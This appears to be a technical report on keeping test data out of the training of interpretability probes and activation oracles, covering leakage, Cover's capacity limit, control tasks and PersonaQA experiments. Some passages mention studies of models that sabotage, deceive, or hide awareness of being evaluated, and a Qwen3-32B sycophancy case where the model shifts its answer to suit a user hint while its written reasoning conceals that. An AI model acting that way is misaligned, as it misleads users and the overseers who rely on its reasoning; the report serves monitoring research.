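# Held-out evaluation of interpretability readers: keeping test data out of the training of probes and activation oracles

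## Readers of activations and the claims their scores support

Held-out evaluation means scoring a trained system on material that was not used to build it. This is standard across machine learning, but it raises particular problems in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because some interpretability tools are themselves trained models. Researchers train such a tool on examples whose answers they already know, then use it on cases where they don't. A benchmark score provides most of their evidence that the tool's answers in those cases are right. If the training examples included the benchmark's questions, or reworded copies of them, a high score may reflect only memorization.

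### Activations and the target model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. The target model is the model whose activations someone wants to interpret.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out how a transformer builds its activations. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, then

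$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here Attn is the attention module, which moves information between tokens, MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. An activation from a middle layer can therefore contain the token itself, traces of earlier text, and whatever the layers so far have computed from them, all summed into one vector. This mixture causes much of the difficulty in judging readers.

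A reader is any trained tool that takes activations as input and reports what they contain. This report covers two kinds, probes and activation oracles.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one label from activations: whether a film review is positive, say, or whether a statement is true. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), by Alain and Bengio. The simplest sort is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and compares the total with a threshold $\tau$:

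$$s(h) = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b, \qquad \text{answer yes if } s(h) > \tau$$

Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and training had produced the weights (0.8, 0.3, −1.0) and the bias −0.2. For the activation (2, −1, 0.5), the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is above a threshold of 0, so the answer is yes.

Fitting the probe means finding weights and a bias that give the right answers on labelled examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception by language models, uses a typical objective, which is to minimise the average of $\log(1 + e^{-y\,s(h)})$, where $y$ is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. This loss is close to zero when the score is large in magnitude and has the right sign, and it grows as the score moves in the wrong direction. The language model stays frozen, and only the probe's weights and bias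 change. Probes need almost no compute to run, which makes them attractive for deployed products. One of the baselines in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is a linear probe that averages its score over all the tokens of a text.

A probe predicts only the label it was trained on, so a researcher with a new question has to collect new labels and train a new probe.

### Oracles

An oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions in ordinary language about activations it is given. Some papers call it a verbalizer or a decoder. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) gave that name to both the task and their question-answer dataset. The version of the paper published in 2026 illustrates the task with a prompt that tells the target model to imagine being a pirate and then asks what colour the sky is. The oracle receives activations from that prompt, along with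 a question about how the assistant will speak, and is trained to answer "Like a pirate".

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, set out to make a general-purpose tool of this, and later work mostly starts from their recipe. Their oracle begins as a copy of the target model. Say a researcher runs the target on a film review and saves the activations of three tokens at layer 18, which is halfway up the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, one of the models they used. The oracle's prompt is then:

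> Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The first three question marks are placeholders with no meaning of their own. After the oracle's second layer, the researcher's code adds one saved activation at each placeholder. With $h_i$ for the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ for the saved one,

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula rescales the saved activation to the length of the vector it joins, so its direction gets through and its original length does not. From there the oracle runs as any language model would and generates an answer. The text of the review never enters its prompt.

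Training covers three tasks. The counts below, taken from the paper's appendix, total one million examples, or about 65 million tokens.

| Training task | Where the text comes from | What the oracle must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | Conversations from the LatentQA dataset | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" | 64,000 |
| Yes/no classification | Seven labelled datasets, 48,000 examples from each | Answer questions such as "Is this statement true?" | 336,000 |
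| Context prediction | Half web pages, half chatbot conversations | Produce the tokens just before or just after the activations | 600,000 |

A system prompt is an instruction that the target model receives before the conversation starts, for example to adopt a persona. In the first task, the activations sometimes come only from the user's message, so the oracle has to detect the system prompt's effect without receiving the prompt's own activations. The classification datasets cover true and false statements, factual relations, sentiment, gender, logical inference, named entities and verb tense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about twenty phrasings of the question for each task. Two-thirds of the classification examples supply a single activation from near the end of the text, because an oracle given the whole sequence could answer many of these questions by recovering the text's wording.

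Context prediction needs no labels, which is why it could supply most of the data. Accounts of it differ. The original paper's main text gives stretches of 1 to 20 tokens, while its appendix gives 1 to 50. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes the original recipe as using only pre-training text, while the original paper's appendix describes an even split between web text and chat, even though Karvonen co-wrote both papers.

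All the training activations come from the original target model, a third each from 25%, 50% and 75% of its depth, and none come from fine-tuned versions of it. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B takes about ten hours on one H100 GPU, so if researchers find test material in the training data of an oracle that size, they can practically remove it and retrain.

### Training, validation and test data

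Whoever builds a reader divides the labelled data into three sets. The training set is used to fit the reader, the validation set to choose the layer, the threshold and the wording of the question, and the test set to score the final version. *Before the Choice* (2026) froze its protocol, sealed the activations from 4,800 test cases and opened them once, with no retraining or threshold changes afterwards. During the study's development stage, one group of classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on the training data but between 0.24 and 0.31 on the validation data, so the training scores alone would have overstated how well they worked on new cases.

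Data is held-out if it wasn't used to fit the reader or choose its settings. For the earlier sentiment question, a test might hold out the wording (a new phrasing, with the same reviews), the single item or fact (a new review), the dataset (reviews from another source), the task (identifying the text's language) or the target model (a fine-tuned copy). A reader can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the term "held-out" isn't very informative unless one also states what was held out.

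Test data is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Leakage is any way that information about test items reaches the reader before the test. The most obvious form is copying test questions into the training set, but training on paraphrases of them is also leakage, as is trying ten prompts on the test set and keeping the best.

Scores are usually accuracy or AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance AUC is 0.5. AUC does not depend on the decision threshold, so it can differ greatly from accuracy. On one yes/no task, Bauer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83 for the same oracle, which tended to answer "No" whatever the question.

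### What a benchmark score is evidence for

People want readers to answer questions that nobody can settle by looking at the text. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model organism, which is a model that researchers fine-tune to have a known hidden fact or behaviour so that they can check a reader's answer against it. The paper gives the model's activations to an oracle trained on the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues and asks, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The answer is useful only if the oracle extracts what the target model represents. A benchmark score is meant to support that claim, on the reasoning that a reader that got the known answers right is probably extracting the unknown ones too.

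Barez and colleagues accept a successful probe as evidence that the activations encode a property, but not as evidence that the model uses it. A reader's wrong answer also doesn't show that the information is missing. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles trained on a model with a hidden word failed to report that word, though it remained decodable from the same activations.

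### Four other explanations of a correct answer

Suppose the target model processes a sentence that mentions the United States. The oracle gets the activations and a question about the country's currency, and it answers "dollar". The oracle may have extracted the currency from activations that represent it, as researchers hope, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

The oracle may have memorised the item. If its training included this sentence with this question, or something close to it, the oracle can recognise the activations and recall the answer, whether or not they encode it.

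Or the dataset may contain a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer but isn't what the question is about. For example, most of the countries in the set might use a dollar. For probes, Barez and colleagues give the example of part of speech, which correlates with word frequency. A probe can pick up frequency and appear to have found grammar.

A third possibility is text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the input text from the activations and answers from that text, without using anything the target model added. The recipe above partly trains this skill, since half of the context-prediction examples, about 300,000, require the oracle to produce the preceding text. Pan and colleagues encountered a version of this problem while building their dataset, and withheld the instruction's activations in some training examples because a decoder could otherwise read the instruction's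 words directly from them.

Finally, the oracle is a language model with its own knowledge of currencies. It often combines this knowledge with text inversion, reconstructing "United States" from the activations and then supplying "dollar" itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, use "privileged" only for information that can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They found that a model given only the text did as well on average as a trained oracle on questions of this sort. Anthropic's summary of the work on activation oracles describes a subtler case, in which a target model may represent several clues about a user without ever combining them into the prediction that the user is Irish. An oracle trained on demographic questions could combine the clues itself, and its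 answer would be correct about the user but would wrongly attribute the prediction to the target model.

A linear probe contains no world knowledge, so the last explanation is mostly a problem for oracles. But the third explanation has a counterpart in probes, because a probe can score well by detecting particular words in the input.

Unseen test data rules out memorisation if the items are new and not rewordings of old ones. It only partly guards against shortcuts. A test set from the same source as the training set has the same shortcuts, so a reader that depends on one will do well on both sets. A shortcut will often fail on a test set from a different source, unless both sources share it. Unseen data does not rule out text inversion or answers drawn from the oracle's own knowledge. An oracle that can reconstruct text can do so for a new sentence, and it can name the currency of Japan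 whether or not Japan came up in training.

Prior knowledge and guessing need a different control from text inversion. The no-activation baseline asks the reader the same question without the activations, which measures how often it can answer correctly from knowledge and guessing alone. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the oracle has to name one of 20 secret words. Without activations, its input is identical for all 20, so it can't be right more than one time in 20. This baseline can't detect text inversion, because removing the activations also removes the information the reader would use to reconstruct the text. A model organism can help detect it. If researchers fine-tune the target model on an invented fact that isn't in the input text, the oracle can't get that fact from the reconstructed text or from its general knowledge.

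## How training on the benchmark raises a reader's score

A linear probe can memorise a small training set, even though it can only draw a flat boundary between its yes and no answers. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and in a space that large a flat boundary can separate almost any small set of examples, whatever their labels.

### How much a linear probe can fit

Thomas Cover worked out the limit in 1965. Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions and label each one positive or negative, which gives $2^p$ possible labellings. Cover counted the labellings for which some flat boundary through the origin puts all the positive points on one side and all the negative points on the other:

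$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Random points almost always meet this condition.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding points one at a time. Start with a separable labelling of $p$ points and add another point. If a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, then a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. If no separating boundary can do this, the labelling extends in only one way. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(p,N-1)$ of the old labellings extend in two ways. Therefore

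$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$$

and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above.

When $p$ is no larger than $N$, the sum comes to $2^p$, so every labelling is separable. A bias adds one dimension because it acts as the weight on an extra 1 appended to every activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, where each activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe with a bias can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 activations in general position.

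The same thing happens in a plane, where a line with a bias has $N = 3$. It can separate three points under all 8 labellings, provided that the points don't lie on one line. With four points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail are those that give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label.

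Past the limit, the fraction of separable labellings stays high at first, then falls sharply. For the 4,096-number probe, it is about 98% at 8,000 examples, exactly half at 8,194, and about six in a million at 8,600.

If a researcher labels 1,000 statements true or false by flipping a coin, a linear probe trained on those labels can still match all 1,000, so a perfect training score with the real labels is no evidence that the activations encode truth. Researchers often penalise large weights, which can stop a probe from fitting its training data perfectly, and real activations may not be in general position. Both can lower the training score, but it still doesn't measure how the probe would do on a new statement.

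### Control tasks and selectivity

Cover's result concerns what a probe could fit, and a probe may fit less in practice. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure what probes do fit. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these random tags, so the probe has to learn them from its own training examples.

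They defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

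The larger network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but by more than 20 points on the control task, so its small lead on the real task may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units removed much of that capacity and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't help here. With 40% dropout, the network's selectivity was 4.1.

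Hewitt and Liang scored these probes on sentences that were not in the training set, but most of the words in those sentences were, so the probes could still use what they had memorised. This also explains how a linear probe reached 71.2% despite Cover's limit. The 39,832 training sentences contain far more tokens than ELMo's activations have dimensions, but the probe only needs to learn one tag per word, and it can recognise a word from its activation.

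Selectivity can also change how we interpret a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy therefore may not mean that it represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer making it easier to identify the word itself, which is often enough to guess its part of speech.

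*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unknown words. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which prompts a language model, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst probe in the study, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help with a control task because its labels are random. That doubt seems right, since the activations identify the word, which the probe needs to look up the memorised tag. A control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

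The control also has to match the shortcut a researcher is worried about. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks more loosely, as assigning random labels to inputs. If every example gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises carries over to new examples, and the control only measures how well the probe fits its training set.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to tailor the control. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers copy them into another run of the model. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label but removes any other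 relationship between activation and label. On average, the real probes' AUC was higher than this control's by 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### A probe scored on its own training data

Researchers still report training scores as if they were test scores, sometimes knowing that they shouldn't. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, published in March 2026, contains one example. The paper tried oracles on several safety-related tasks, including detecting sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user. It found about 200 prompts on which Qwen3-32B reliably switched from answer A to answer B when the prompt hinted that the user preferred B. The model's written reasoning then defended B without mentioning the user. In the test, the oracle had to answer questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?" for 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without.

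The oracle did poorly, with an AUC of 0.60 when it received activations from the model's whole response. The authors' summary puts its AUC at around 0.55. A probe that they trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but they evaluated it on its training data and say that this figure is therefore probably an overestimate. That caveat appears further down than the summary, which gives the probe's figure right after the oracle's and so makes the oracle look much worse than a simple classifier.

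The score of 0.77 may be a large overestimate. By Cover's count, an unrestricted linear probe that receives one activation per response could separate 20 responses perfectly and get an AUC of 1. This probe scored lower, presumably because the authors restricted it or trained it on many activations from each response. In either case, 0.77 measures how well the probe fitted those labels, and the probe might do no better than chance on new responses.

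The oracle had no labelled examples of this task, so its score measures how well it handles an unfamiliar question, while the probe had trained on that question and on the answers. Even if both scores had come from new data, the sample would be too small. With 10 examples of each kind, a reader that guesses at random gets an AUC of 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.13, so the oracle's 0.60 is less than one standard error above chance. A fairer comparison would train the probe on some of the 200 prompts and score both readers on the rest.

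The oracle's result is poor whatever the probe shows, but the probe could help explain why. If a probe could detect sycophancy in new responses, the activations would contain the information and the oracle would have missed it. Without that evidence, the activations may contain no usable signal. The abstract of the conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, says only that the oracle cannot reliably tell the two kinds of response apart. It doesn't mention the probe.

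### How much a partial leak adds

In the sycophancy comparison, all of the probe's test items were also training items. More often only part of a benchmark leaks. Let $c$ be the share of test items that leaked, $a$ the reader's accuracy on clean items and $m$ its accuracy on leaked ones. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-c)\,a + c\,m$$

Suppose 30% of the benchmark's items leaked into a reader's training data, and the reader gets 55% of the clean items and 95% of the leaked ones right. Its score is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.67. On a balanced yes/no benchmark, where guessing scores 0.50, a reader that barely beats guessing on clean items would seem to have found information in the activations. It would also rank above a reader that scored 0.60 without training on any test items.

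The leak adds $c(m-a)$, or 0.12 here, to the score. Weak readers gain the most from a leak because they have the most room to improve. If everything leaks, $c$ is 1 and $a$ drops out of the formula, which is why the sycophancy probe's score contains no information about new responses.

A researcher who discovers a leak after publication can use the formula in reverse:

$$a = \frac{\text{score} - c\,m}{1-c}$$

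Even when the accuracy on leaked items, $m$, is unknown, it can't be more than 1, so a score of 0.67 with 30% leakage means that the accuracy on clean items, $a$, was at least 0.37 / 0.7, or about 0.53. If the leaked items had given the reader no advantage, $a$ would be 0.67. When the original answers are available, it is better to score the clean and leaked items separately, though part of the difference may be due to difficulty if the leaked items happened to be easier.

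The formula works for accuracy, which is an average over items, but not directly for AUC, which compares pairs of one positive and one negative example. If 30% of the positive examples and 30% of the negative ones leaked, then neither example leaked in only 49% of the pairs, one leaked in 42%, and both leaked in 9%.

### PersonaQA

All of this assumes that someone can list the leaked items, which is harder with an oracle because it can learn the answers from ordinary text without training on any benchmark questions. Li and colleagues studied this with PersonaQA, a set of facts about fictional people that Karvonen and colleagues later reused to test activation oracles.

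The set has 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these texts, then gave it the prompt "My name is" followed by a person's name. A reader received the resulting activations and had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for". An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

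They made three versions of the facts, and fine-tuned a separate target model on each:

- In the correlated version, the facts fit stereotypes about the name. Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the same people have each other's attributes, so Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing.
- In the invented version, names and attributes are both made up. Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

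The main reader was a copy of Llama trained on LatentQA with the method of Pan and colleagues. It had not been trained on any of the PersonaQA texts.

| Facts the target model learned | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

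The reader's accuracy on countries fell from 0.72 to 0.03 when the facts no longer matched the names, so the 0.72 is not good evidence that the reader extracts what the target model learned. Li and colleagues also scored the reader's answers about the shuffled target model against the original countries, which that model had not been taught, and accuracy was 0.94. The reader was evidently recognising a name like Mohammad Aziz from the activations and guessing a likely country. The pattern was the same with Ministral, a model from a different family, where accuracy on countries fell from 1.00 to 0.01 and then to zero.

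Li and colleagues compare their shuffling to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, but a high score means the opposite in the two experiments. In the control tasks, ELMo had never learned the random tags, so a probe that predicted them well had memorised them. Li and colleagues trained their target model on the shuffled facts, so a reader that extracts the model's knowledge should score well.

The zeros in the invented version are harder to interpret, because the reader could have failed for several reasons. The target model had learned many of the facts, since it completed sentences about these people correctly between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the attribute. But it may not retrieve a person's favourite food while processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna". The scores are also averages over the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, and the model may retrieve some facts in later layers.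 And a reader whose training data never included the word "Veloria" is unlikely to produce it, even from activations that represent it.

### A reader that has learned the facts

Li and colleagues next gave the reader the missing vocabulary. They made a larger invented set of 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, and trained the target model on texts about all of them. They built a new reader by training a base Llama model on texts about 160 of the people and then on LatentQA, and they tested it on the other 40. The reader had therefore learned the words and the invented world but no facts about the people in the test.

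They also ran Patchscopes, an older method that inserts an activation into a language model and has the model continue a phrase, without training it to read activations. They used the language model that had learned the invented facts. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each attribute.

The decisive experiment kept these readers but replaced the target model with a Llama model that had never been trained on the invented people. The Llama model's activations could not contain these people's countries or favourite foods, so a reader that reports only information in the target model's activations should have scored zero.

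| Reader | Had the target model learned the facts? | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA-trained | Yes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| LatentQA-trained | No | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Patchscopes | Yes | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Patchscopes | No | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
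| Linear probe | Yes | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The two methods answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time about facts that the target model had never learned. The LatentQA-trained reader averaged 0.24 when the target model had learned the facts and 0.27 when it hadn't, and Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and 0.37. Since the scores were about the same either way, there is little reason to attribute those in the "Yes" rows to the target model's knowledge.

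Li and colleagues conclude that the readers were drawing on their own knowledge. That is probably true in a broad sense, but it could mean that a reader recalled facts about a particular person, or only that it had learned which answers were possible. To tell which, we need to know whether the reader had trained on the people in the test, and the paper is ambiguous about this. It describes the final experiment as using names that the reader knows, but it also says that the experiment follows the usual evaluation, which for this reader meant the 40 people held out from its training.

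The reader scored only 0.45 on food and 0.26 on sport, so it seems more likely to have guessed among possible answers it knew than to have recalled facts about the people named. Before the LatentQA training, its base model could correctly complete 93% of sentences about the favourite foods of people in its training texts, and 97% of those about their sports. If the test had used those people, and the reader had recognised their names and recalled the facts, it should have scored far higher, though it may have forgotten a good deal during the LatentQA training.

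Guessing works fairly well here because the label sets are so small. With ten equally common sports, a random guess is right 10% of the time. If some answers are more common, a reader can do better by favouring them. For example, if 45% of the people had the same favourite food, always naming it would score 0.45. With only 40 people in a test, each one is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a score of 0.12 can't be distinguished from random guessing. Small label sets may also explain why the earlier zeros disappeared, since the new reader had learned a short list of the invented words and the original had learned none.

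Each probe had 160 training activations of 4,096 numbers, so it could have fitted almost any assignment of attributes to people. Only its score on the 40 held-out activations is informative, and that was between 0.18 and 0.38. These scores are not far above guessing, so they are weak evidence that the activations contained the facts, though Li and colleagues think the probe's answers more likely came from the activations than from the probe itself. Country is an especially poor test because the target model itself could complete only 20% of sentences about people's countries.

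Patchscopes also benefited from lenient scoring. Li and colleagues inserted each activation into each of the language model's 32 layers in turn and counted the question as correct if any of the 32 answers contained the right word. If each answer were an independent guess among ten options, at least one would be right 97% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{32}$). Real answers overlap heavily and many don't name an option, so the actual advantage is smaller.

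Li and colleagues checked this on the shuffled version of PersonaQA, where Patchscopes had scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. They prompted an ordinary Llama model 32 times without any activations and applied the same rule. It scored 0.19 on both, so most of the apparent success came from the number of attempts. Searching for a word anywhere in the output also causes errors. With Ministral, Patchscopes was credited with one correct answer about the invented people because the correct word appeared inside a longer word.

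Lenient scoring can't explain the LatentQA-trained reader's results, because the reader gave only one answer to each question. Small label sets probably explain most of them, and recall of individual people may explain the rest. Both come from what the reader learned in training. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a reader can score well above zero without the target model's knowledge, and weaker evidence that it does so by remembering particular facts.

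Two other PersonaQA experiments support the broader conclusion. In the first, Li and colleagues used Patchscopes to describe people from the shuffled version. Accuracy was 1% to 3% when the reader hadn't learned the shuffled facts, whether or not the target model had, and 19% to 35% when both had. In the second, the prompt listed a person's attributes and the reader had to produce the full name. Accuracy was 15% to 19% when both models had trained on the shuffled facts, and zero when only the target model had. Neither experiment shows where the answers came from when both models had learned the facts, which is why the test with a target model that hadn't learned them is so useful.

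The reader in that test had learned about the invented people from biographies and interviews before it saw any activations. A search of its LatentQA training data for PersonaQA questions would have found none. The same problem can arise when researchers build an oracle from a copy of a model organism already fine-tuned on a hidden fact. The copy starts with the fact in its weights, so it may report the fact correctly whatever activations it receives.

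## Deciding what to hold out

What to hold out depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. In one of their examples, researchers claimed that a model could predict gene mutations in new patients, but they had tested it on patients who were also in its training set. The same test would have been fair for a claim about new samples from patients already in the training set. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 reviews covering 17 fields and found leakage in every field, with 329 papers affected. By May 2024, their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

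### A ladder of held-out units

For readers of activations, the options form a rough ladder from the narrowest claim to the broadest.

| Held-out unit | Leak it closes | Claim it supports | Cost in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Exact copies of test rows | The reader works on more rows from the same texts | None |
| Source document or prompt | Nearby tokens, other layers, other sampled answers, translations | It works on new texts from the same collection | Few rows, but fewer independent texts to train on |
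| Entity or fact | Facts the reader learned about a particular person or thing | It works on people or facts it hasn't trained on | Every item that mixes training and test entities |
| Label or attribute | Surface signs of each category in training | It detects a kind of case missing from training | All training examples of that category |
| Dataset | Shortcuts in one collection's wording or format | It works on data from elsewhere | A second labelled dataset |
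| Type of task | Habits learned from the training tasks | It answers new kinds of question | A whole task from the training mixture |
| Target model | Peculiarities of one model's activations | It works on a changed or different model | Another model to run and label |

Holding out a larger unit, such as a dataset, doesn't automatically hold out the smaller units within it, such as people. The training and test datasets may both contain questions about the same celebrities, so a researcher who wants to claim that a reader works on new datasets and new people has to check that neither appeared in training.

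Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured the effect of holding out people. They trained a small neural network to predict, from a language model's activations, whether the model had answered correctly on a benchmark that asks it to choose between two scientists. For Llama 3.1 8B, the benchmark had about three questions per person. The network's AUC was 0.904 when they assigned questions to the training and test sets at random, and 0.765 when they kept all the questions about a person in the same set. The second figure comes from their table, while their text gives 0.730. The drop is large either way, though the two tests also differed slightly in procedure.

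Their own method deletes influential words from the question and tracks how the model's preference between the two answers shifts. Its AUC hardly changed, from 0.917 on the random split to 0.908 on the grouped one. The two methods look almost equally good on the random split, but the network is far behind on the grouped split, so leakage can change which reader looks better. *Refnd* (2026) found something similar with biological sequences. A small neural network beat a linear model by 0.065 in correlation on a random split, but the lead disappeared once the researchers kept related sequences together.

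Grouping doesn't always matter. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors in reasoning, using many variants of each underlying problem. Keeping all the variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUC by at most 0.003 on any of five models. It is hard to predict whether grouping will matter for a given dataset, but scoring a probe with and without it takes little compute, and the gap between the scores roughly measures how much shared sources helped.

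The same paper also held out a label. The researchers trained a probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each type. The probes still flagged the type they hadn't been trained on, which is evidence that they weren't just detecting the typical wording of each error.

Holding out prompts or entities can't remove a shortcut that is present throughout a dataset. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows this with a classifier that counted words in the prompt and used no activations. It reached an AUC of 0.993 on 400 items, even though no prompt was in both the training and test sets. A probe could do as well by detecting the same words, so the ladder includes a separate dataset.

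In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues hold out the dataset for a task that involves predicting whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. They built two training sets of 46,160 rows each, one from maths and logic prompts and one from four unrelated datasets. They tested readers trained on each set with the same maths puzzles, so a difference in score can't come from one test being harder.

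Without that precaution, a reader can score higher on a supposedly harder test. Tong and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.910 on new scientists and 0.931 on athletes, musicians and buildings. They suspect the second set contains more famous names, which would make it easier.

The last unit is the target model. Karvonen and colleagues applied each oracle only to the model it had trained on and to fine-tuned copies of that model, so their results don't show whether an oracle trained on one model family could read activations from another. Direct transfer would often be impossible anyway, because activations from different families can differ in length and encode things in different directions.

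### Near-copies in activation data

A few texts can produce a huge activation dataset. A single 500-token document gives 18,000 activations in a 36-layer model, and all of them are related. If a researcher splits these activations at random, nearly every test activation will be closely related to some in the training set.

Activations at different layers are related because each layer only adds to its input. This matters most for readers trained on several layers, such as the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues. If a sentence's layer 18 activations are in the training set and its layer 19 activations are in the test set, the reader may be able to answer correctly just by recognising the sentence.

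Neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested how much this overlap helps a probe. They gave language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by random processes with hidden states, and trained linear probes to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. They trained each probe on 1,000 random positions from the last 5,000 in a sequence and tested it on the other 4,000. About three-quarters of the test positions were therefore within three tokens of a training position.

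Balcells and colleagues then repeated the test in two stricter ways, by training on one continuous block and testing on the rest, and by testing on a separate sequence. They scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for. Over 240 combinations of model and process, the median $R^2$ was 0.986 for the random split, 0.970 for the block and 0.976 for the separate sequence, so training on tokens next to the test tokens usually raised the score very little. But for one slowly changing process in Qwen3.5-9B, $R^2$ fell from 0.88 with the random split to 0.64 with the block and 0.74 with the separate sequence. They suggest, but have not tested, that 1,000 consecutive positions cover too little of this process's range of behaviour. If so, part of the drop comes from less varied training data rather than from keeping neighbouring tokens out of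 training.

Answers sampled from the same prompt are also related. Ivanova and colleagues' 46,160 maths rows come from only 36 prompts, nearly 1,300 rows each. They took their validation and test items from other prompts, and balanced the test items so that each prompt's positives and negatives differ in number by at most one. A reader therefore gains nothing on this test by learning only which prompts tend to produce a "yes".

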